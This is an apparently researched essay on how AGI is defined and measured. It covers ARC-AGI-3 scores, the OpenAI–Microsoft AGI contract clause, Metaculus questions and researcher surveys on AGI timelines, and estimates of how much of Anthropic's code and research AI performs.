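ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and it now publishes both scores. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models because it is the same for all of them. But the adapter is a fairer test of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as a person does. The people in San Francisco remembered why they had made their last move, and nobody considered that outside help, as a harness with a built-in strategy for mazes would be.

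ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up in which it could write and run programs. In the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize keeps this result separate because its testers had no computer to program.

### What a perfect score measures

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It says people are still more efficient than brute-force methods, but that leading models tend either to miss the point of a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, and one entry recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing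 and that it was facing west.

It needed a great deal of computing to be this efficient. The adapter run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. A human tester cost ARC Prize about $13 per game, plus the $5 for finishing, so people would still be well ahead if efficiency were measured in money.

Researchers disagree about which ability limited the earlier models. ARC Prize meant the games to test reasoning and took the Duke result as proof that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. A model receives each screen as thousands of numbers, while a person sees a picture. The Duke result doesn't settle the question, because the harness let the model run code on past screens, which may have helped it with perception as well as planning.

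*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) objects more generally that a person and a machine can make similar moves without having formed the same idea of the game, so counting moves shows only that a system behaves economically. On this view, a better test of adaptive reasoning would change something relevant partway through and check whether the reasoning changes with it. ARC-AGI-3's later levels do something like this by adding new rules, but the game's basic workings stay fixed.

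### Easy for people and hard for AI

Chollet's rule is that AGI has arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI any longer. Before the full release of version three, ARC Prize wrote of the gap between people and AI, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

Under this rule no single test can establish AGI. A perfect score removes one kind of task from the list, and somebody then has to look for another. *ARC-AGI-3* called the gap "definitionally a moving target" while models were still scoring under 1%, so ARC Prize had announced, before anyone passed the latest version, that it would revise the test. Its publicity was less careful. Semafor reported that the foundation said the new test would warn when true AGI arrived, and the post about human testers called its data "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. Someone who had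 read only the publicity could fairly have expected a score of 100% to show that AGI had arrived.

ARC Prize's September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Others did claim it was AGI, but Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The post's reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of the world. Chollet had told a reporter at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is consistent with the foundation's current position.

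The rule shares a weakness that Hayes and Ford found in the Turing test, because failing to find an easy task that defeats AI doesn't prove that none exists. The rule also doesn't specify which tasks count. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is easy for people, but Chollet's series has never included a physical task.

ARC Prize may drop the rule that tasks should be easy for people when it makes the next version. It is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself, and few of the people it paid to play games in San Francisco would find either easy.

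## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

ARC Prize can keep looking for tasks that machines can't do, since nobody's legal rights depend on the answer, but companies that put AGI into a contract need to know the day it arrives. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest early investor, had a provision of this kind, which became known as the AGI clause, from 2019 until April 2026. It changed form several times, and the public knows it only from the companies' summaries, press reports and court documents.

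### The Charter's definition, word by word

The definition came from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles that described the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a mission statement, whose readers only need a rough idea of what the company wants to build, but it is much harder to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

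"Humans" could mean average adults, competent professionals or the best person in each trade. A program that drafts contracts better than the average adult is unremarkable, because the average adult can't draft one. "Outperform" leaves out cost, so it is unclear whether a program that keeps perfect accounts for ten times a bookkeeper's wage has outperformed the bookkeeper. "Highly autonomous" sets no limit on how much a person may check or correct the system's work.

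"Most" can refer to the number of jobs or to what they pay. Suppose a town has 100 workers. Sixty of them clean, cook or look after the sick for $30,000 a year each, and forty work at desks for $100,000 each. A system that outperformed only the desk workers would beat people in 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay 69% of the town's wages ($4 million of $5.8 million). The system would therefore be AGI only if "most" refers to pay. Counting wages also leaves out parents looking after their own children, who do valuable work but earn no wage for it.

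The work people are paid to do also changes. Most people once worked on farms, where machines now do nearly all the ploughing and threshing. Nobody concludes that tractors outperform humans at most work, because people moved to other jobs. If AI takes over many tasks, the price of those tasks will probably fall and people will move to work that AI does badly. A system could then outperform people at most of the work they did in 2018 but at only a small part of the work employers pay them for by then.

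Finally, the definition seems to describe an ability, which a system could have before any employer has tried it. Testing that ability fairly would take a sample of the world's paid work, from plumbing to surgery. Waiting until the system was actually doing most of that work would be easier, because employment statistics would show it, but the answer might come years too late for a contract.

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

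The Charter also shows why OpenAI wanted a limit on what investors could own. The company committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It expected to need a great deal of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of that commitment. If one system could do most paid work, an investor with the exclusive right to sell it might collect much of what the world now pays in wages.

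In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI had insisted on limiting the licence to pre-AGI technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. OpenAI later stated on its website, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, that the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system the board determined to be AGI.

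Under OpenAI's own wording, Microsoft would have kept the earlier models, though some accounts say that all of its rights would have lapsed. But those models would have had to compete with a system better than people at most jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, understood the danger of depending on a partner. In an April 2022 email that GeekWire describes, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had once hired the much smaller Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it.

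This version kept most of the original concern, but it relied on six board members to apply a loose definition against the interests of OpenAI's main funder. Court exhibits from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, suggest how hard that might have been. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had no seat on the board but could veto changes to the company's structure. When the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft prepared within days to hire him and his team, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman was back by the following Tuesday night, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had turned down at least one candidate for the new board. Musk's side selected these documents, so the record is partial, but a board that could not uphold its dismissal of its own chief executive would probably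 have struggled to deny Microsoft OpenAI's most valuable system.

Musk feared that the board would never invoke the clause. In his 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*, he suggested that an OpenAI system called Q* might already be AGI, and objected that Microsoft kept its access because the board had made no such finding. The claim about Q* was weak by the Charter's definition, since no system of the time could do most paid work. But Musk had identified a real gap, because the clause took effect only if the board chose to act.

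### About $100 billion in profit

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies contained a far more exact test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The documents put these profits at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's account of the report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies added this condition to wording close to the Charter's.

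Evidence from the Musk trial in May 2026 supports the size of the figure. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The memo doesn't confirm that the investors' maximum return defined AGI. The public evidence for that is still The Information's report.

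Tying AGI to profit had some logic. In 2019 OpenAI capped what investors could earn, so that anything beyond the cap would serve its mission. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted at the time that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than 90% of public companies. The reported AGI test also limited investors' rights, because Microsoft's claim would end once OpenAI had a system that could pay the investors in full. But it put the investors first. Microsoft would have kept its rights even to a system that did most of the world's work, until that system could also pay them in full.

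Profit can be wrong in both directions as a measure of what the Charter describes. Large technology companies have earned more than $100 billion from phones, software and advertising without building anything like AGI. But a system that could do most jobs might earn little if several rivals had equally good systems and competition drove down the price. The figure was also less exact than it looks, because the test was whether systems were able to generate the profit, which somebody would have had to predict.

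The threshold for AGI may not have been a fixed sum. Microsoft's $92 billion target was due to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four increases of 20% would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold was set to rise too, the companies had agreed in advance to move the goalposts every year, but nobody has reported whether it was.

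A source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration of AGI before 2030 than OpenAI's website implied. OpenAI later said it had "extended" Microsoft's rights through 2032, which fits this account because it suggests the rights already had an end date.

### An expert panel

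On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The same day, OpenAI (2025) published a summary of new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The table compares these terms with those that replaced them six months later.

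| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft and its Azure cloud service | until AGI | ended, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |
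| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI, with payment spread over a longer period | through 2030, up to a total cap |

The summary did not define AGI or explain who would choose the experts. In a joint statement in February, OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) said that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, which confirms that one existed. Outsiders could not tell whether it still involved $100 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, had been just as dismissive.

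Giving the decision to a more independent panel was a sensible answer to the conflict of interest in the older version, but it mainly protected Microsoft. OpenAI now stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it could then stop sharing revenue and sell through other cloud companies. The panel could block a declaration made for those reasons. But the published terms gave it no power to begin an inquiry itself, so it could not have helped if OpenAI had kept quiet about a system that qualified. Microsoft would also have kept its licence to OpenAI's models after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", so the verdict no longer decided whether Microsoft could use AGI.

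OpenAI also removed the limit on investors' profits at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%.

### Payments regardless of progress

On the day of the February statement, OpenAI also announced an investment of up to $50 billion from Amazon. Part of that money depends on a milestone that is not disclosed in the public filings, and some journalists guessed that it was AGI. Altman hinted at what was coming when he told CNBC that day, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*.

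On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison read that phrase as the end of the clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. According to The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate trigger for the new terms was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their existing contract. The clause therefore seems to have disappeared during a dispute over cloud computing, and no published account suggests that either company thought AGI was about to arrive.

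### Whether the public lost anything

OpenAI gave two good reasons for the new agreement, flexibility and certainty. Microsoft no longer has to fear that a declaration of AGI, a concept nobody can define, will undo years of investment, as the Brazilian magazine Exame points out in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). OpenAI knows when its payments will stop. Under the October terms, the two companies could have ended up in court over whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, with billions of dollars at stake. The change also removed a financial reason for OpenAI to call a system AGI. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made remarks about AGI in September 2026, no payment to Microsoft depended on them.

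The case against removing the clause rests on what the Charter was meant to prevent. If OpenAI now builds a system that does most of the world's paid work, its published terms with Microsoft will not change, and Microsoft will have a licence to that system until 2032 and an uncapped share of the profits. The remaining safeguard is the Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation's wealth rises with the company's share price.

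Most of this loss happened before April 2026. By October 2025 at the latest, Microsoft had gained the right to use models made after AGI. It may have had that right since 2023, if The Information's source was right about access until 2030. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended only after AGI, but the April agreement ended them at once. That is a little closer to the Charter's aim of spreading the benefits widely, although the first to gain are other very large cloud companies.

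The April changes to the contract removed the need for anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether it had built AGI. Exame adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it had built AGI, but the terms published in October did not include such a duty either. The clause might have led to a public verdict, but only if OpenAI had asked for one.

OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise depends on the same definition of AGI. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so somebody would have to forecast the arrival of AGI as well as recognise it.

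## Forecasting questions and expert surveys: how wording changes the predicted date

Thousands of people publicly make forecasts of this kind on Metaculus, the site where forecasters follow Kurzweil's bet. Anyone can enter a date or a probability, revise it at any time and earn points once the answer is known. The site publishes a median, the date with half of the forecast probability before it and half after. To award points, Metaculus needs an answer that both sides will accept, so every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine its answer.

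Making a question precise enough to forecast changes what is being asked. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger wanted to know whether a group of philanthropists would manage to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. To get a forecast, the blogger asked an AI forecasting program how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it answered 7%. A cut of a quarter would have been just as precise and easier to reach. The program also noted that the United States has no routine count of colds, so a halving might be hard to prove even if it happened.

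A forecast is harder to check when it leaves out the conditions. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* and grades the previous year's predictions on every condition they set. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it a year later without a definition.

### Four conditions for one system

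The best-known exact version dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters for the date of a system that could do four things. It first had a bolder title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The opening text admitted that AGI is hard to define and described its own bar as "arguably somewhat lower" than that of a related question. A single system has to

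- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest, which was for typed conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd-type sentences, such as WinoGrande;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
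- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person was supposed to find all four tasks easy. The system also had to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This rule excludes a bundle of four specialised programs but allows a single model trained specially on all four tasks.

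Machines have met most of these conditions, if not always strictly. Jones and Bergen's experiments satisfy the first fairly well, though a sceptic could argue about "reliably", and a model passed 90% on WinoGrande in about 2021. Current models are far beyond school mathematics, but a strict judge could still reject them because companies seldom publish their training data and use much of the public web, which almost certainly contains more than ten SAT papers. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted everything except the Atari game as done.

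In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s game, an explorer collects keys and dodges traps in a maze of rooms. The game is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points. The Metaculus question was still open when the site last showed its forecasts, between July and October 2026. The median forecast was then 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

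### The last condition sets the date

A forecasting question that requires four conditions resolves on the date the last one is met. Suppose models met three of the conditions for "weakly general AI" in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and somebody demonstrates the fourth, an achievement in an old video game, in 2028. The question then resolves to 2028. So for some time, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" has mostly been the forecast date for that achievement.

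The predicted date also depends on whether anyone will run the test. The question resolves on a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, and a company selling models to businesses has little reason to spend 100 hours of play on Montezuma's Revenge. A system could therefore be able to pass without anyone recording it.

The history of the median fits this explanation. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One bettor bet on "no", citing the game and the unified-system rule. By October 2025 the median had moved to 17 October 2027, and by June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. Over those months AI systems went from failing nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to solving nearly all of them. Since the predicted date moved later while AI systems improved this fast, it probably doesn't measure what most readers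 think it does.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, by whybyfire, argues that the question has seemed resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that played 57 Atari games, appeared. That is too generous, because these were two separate systems and GPT-3 could not solve a single ARC puzzle.

The game condition also has merit because it tests whether a system can learn by acting, which is close to what Chollet cares about. The other three conditions test what a system knows or how it talks. At least one Metaculus forecaster thought the question would be far from AGI without the game. But this particular game has become a poor proxy for learning by acting, since leading models now work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people do. Those games are turn-based, so they don't show whether a model can time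 a jump over a rolling skull, but hardly anyone who worries about AGI is worried about that kind of timing.

If any three of the four conditions had been enough, no single condition could have delayed the answer, but a system that can't learn anything new would have qualified. Requiring all four excludes systems as narrow as Deep Blue and also lets the least relevant condition determine the date.

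### Barnett's Ferrari

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on Kurzweil's bet, also wrote a stricter one on "general" rather than "weakly general" AI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the March 2026 wording, which sets tasks that at least some humans can do. This is a much higher bar than tasks a typical graduate finds easy. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and uses judges told to ask difficult questions and identify the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using any suitable robot body. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many academic subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and do well on a set of programming problems.

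An earlier wording, which Longterm Wiki also preserves, required at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. By March 2026 the wording no longer included the 75% minimum. A system that scored 95% in 52 of the 57 subjects and 40% in the other five would average just over 90%, so it would meet the new criteria but not the old ones. A minimum score for each subject is one of the few simple ways to detect jagged abilities, where an AI system does very well at one task and very badly at a similar one.

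Barnett later offered another Metaculus question as a clearer definition of AGI, replacing the list of requirements with a single Turing test. The test is long (at least two hours), informed (every judge and every human player is an expert on how current AI fails) and adversarial (all of them try to make the machine lose). The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human players. Because there is only one condition, an irrelevant requirement can't delay the date. But the machine still has to imitate a human to pass, so the date could fall years after a machine can do everyone's job.

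Critics have called the Ferrari version both too strict and too lenient. A system that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot arm would change the world without resolving the question. And because every task on the list is short, a system could complete them all and still be unable to hold down a job, where work runs for weeks and isn't posed as a question.

The table shows how the medians for both questions have moved. *When* refers to the date on which Metaculus displayed the forecast.

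| When | "Weakly general" AI | Barnett's "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | – | 2055 |
| June 2025 | – | 2033 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey report, is the source of the first two figures. It also argues that the goalposts for AGI are "relatively fixed" because people define AGI by what humans can do. The surveys of AI researchers give reason to doubt that claim.

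### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. All had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey used two wordings to ask when machines would outperform people at everything.

One wording defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

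The researchers assigned the questions at random, which makes it unlikely that one group simply contained more sceptics. About tasks, 1,714 people answered, and 774 answered about occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of their doing every occupation by 2116, 69 years later.

Taken literally, this makes little sense. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and full automation should arrive at about the same time or earlier. Yet the predicted dates have been more than sixty years apart in all three surveys in the series. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation a 50% chance only after 122 years.

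Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and their experiment can't isolate a cause because the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but hardly all seven decades unless respondents thought a disaster very likely. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or thought of employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

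The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last. By then they were probably thinking about the hardest case. "Every task" includes hard cases too, but nothing in that question prompted people to look for them. If this is right, respondents dated full automation by the last occupation to be automated, just as Metaculus dates its milestone by the last of its four conditions to be met.

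Smaller changes in wording also affect the predicted date. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. For the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

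The published date also depends on how the answers are combined. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance rises over time, and then averaged the curves. If three respondents in ten think a milestone will practically never arrive, the overall average reaches 50% only when the other seven give it an average chance of about 71%. The published date can therefore be much later than the one a typical respondent would name.

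Changing the threshold in a question also changes the predicted date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could automate the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% of them within 50 years.

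### A panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a similar question between April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did.

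The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will ever happen and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, also gave an 80% chance, with 2047 as the date. Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the condition that it happens at all. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%, and interpolating between the experts' two dates puts this at around 2057.

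Differences in wording can't fully explain the differences in predicted dates. The LEAP definition leaves out physical work and tolerates a high cost, so it is much easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply", but the panel's date is no earlier than the one from 2023. Metaculus forecasters expect Barnett's system, which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari, twenty years before LEAP's experts expect one that needn't do physical work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

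### Dates that travel without their criteria

Public reports of these forecasts usually leave out the conditions attached to them. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of AGI, but it reports that Metaculus gave a 50% probability of "AGI" by 2033 without mentioning the question's conditions, which include a Turing test and assembling a model car. It also gives the result of the 2023 survey as 2040, when it was 2047.

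Careful organisations also misstate the questions, in subtler ways. RAND's review describes the survey's forecast for full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues had suggested that some respondents might have misread the question in the same way. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own post summarises its definition as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

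The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report presented one result, 23%, as a plain probability, but its forecasters had predicted how their fellow panellists would later judge events. After readers objected, the institute restored the original wording, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasters may not always stick to the criteria. A user who sees "When will the first general AI system be devised?" may enter a date for AGI as they imagine it. The bettor who cited Montezuma's Revenge had obviously read the criteria, but nobody knows how many of the roughly 1,800 others had.

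### Whether a flawed question is better than none

Defenders of these questions can point out that a forecast with conditions can turn out wrong, which lets people learn from it. Benaich's "AGI 2027" can't be tested in this way. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, by a little. Todd's own March 2025 figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were also too low.

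Keeping a question's wording fixed also helps track how forecasts change, even if the date itself means little. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Barnett's median moved from 2055 to 2030 in under five years. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction solid across methods and definitions, but the exact dates fragile. Changes in a forecast can still mislead, as when the weak question's median moved later for a while for reasons that had little to do with AI in general.

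These arguments for exact questions are strongest when the condition is close to what people want to know, such as a score on a particular test next year. They are weaker for AGI. Someone deciding whether to retrain, or a government planning for mass unemployment, learns little from the date when an AI is expected to assemble a toy Ferrari, and a precise date can look more authoritative than an honest "probably within ten years". The philosopher Toby Ord defends vaguer terms for some purposes. But the conditions of an exact question are at least public, so readers can see what is wrong with them.

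When a forecasting question doesn't set exact conditions, whoever judges it has to make the hard decision. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had only seven traders, and its price implied a 76% chance that a system that isn't AGI would meet Barnett's criteria. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

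## Measures of automated software work: share of code and length of task

Forecasts made in interviews usually have no written conditions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The concern behind such figures is that AI will take over the work of software engineers and then of AI researchers, which could make AI improve much faster. The share of code that AI writes is a convenient proxy because companies record every change to their software.

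About seven months later Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly, though journalists reported his first answer.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, compared the claim with Amodei's other statements and with what Anthropic employees told him privately. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared code base. A minority of teams had reached 90%. He judged that the forecast had failed, and guessed that it would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

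Greenblatt read the forecast generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about code everywhere. Claude gave the forecast an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of code that reached production.

### What "90% of code" can mean

Amodei left open several choices that change the number.

- The code could be everything that anyone programs, the work of professional engineers, or the output of one AI company that uses its own product as much as it can.
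- Engineers merge some code and throw the rest away. A script that somebody runs once to tidy a data file may be useful, but people don't usually include it when they say how much code an engineer has written.
- AI makes it cheap to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as a web page for browsing the results of one experiment. Greenblatt counted this code if employees sometimes do that kind of work, but he left out code that AI systems produce as training material for other AI systems.
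- An engineer can dictate a function almost line by line or ask for a finished feature in one sentence. In both cases AI has written the code.

The second choice alone could explain the gap between Greenblatt's figure and Amodei's. Suppose an engineer merges 100 handwritten lines and 100 AI-written lines in a week, and the AI also writes 800 lines of one-off scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's share would be closer to 90% if one-off scripts counted.

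Other companies' figures differ in the same ways. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* lists 75% for Google, over 65% of new code for Snap, and 84% of shipped code for the financial company Chime, a figure that includes code people wrote with AI assistance. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Repositories also hold code from years ago, so that share would rise slowly even if AI wrote every new line.

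Some people took Amodei's forecast to be about jobs. In September 2025 he complained that they thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, he expected a company where AI writes 90% of the code to need just as many engineers, or more. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

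### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public and stated in the filing that Claude had written over 90% of contributions to its code in September. The figure comes from the company's internal records. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't include how much AI-written code went into use without human editing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, since it sells the coding tool that its engineers use.

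Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. If "contributions" means merged code, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after he made it. Greenblatt's guess was much closer, though perhaps still a little early.

When Greenblatt thought the share was about half, he also wrote that even 90% would be less impressive than it sounds and would probably make engineers less than twice as productive. So anyone who is now unimpressed by the filing for his reasons isn't moving the goalposts. Amodei had said in the original interview that programmers would still need to specify the app's design and the conditions it had to meet.

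A month before the filing, Anthropic had published an estimate closer to the concern about AI research. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method. Anthropic used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

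More than 90% of the work reached at least AL3, so about two thirds of it was at the "collaborates" level. On such a task, Claude might write all the code, and the filing would count it all as Claude's even though a person had directed the work closely, so the two figures don't conflict. No area reached AL5, and an amended filing in November said that people still drive the development of Anthropic's models, as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports.

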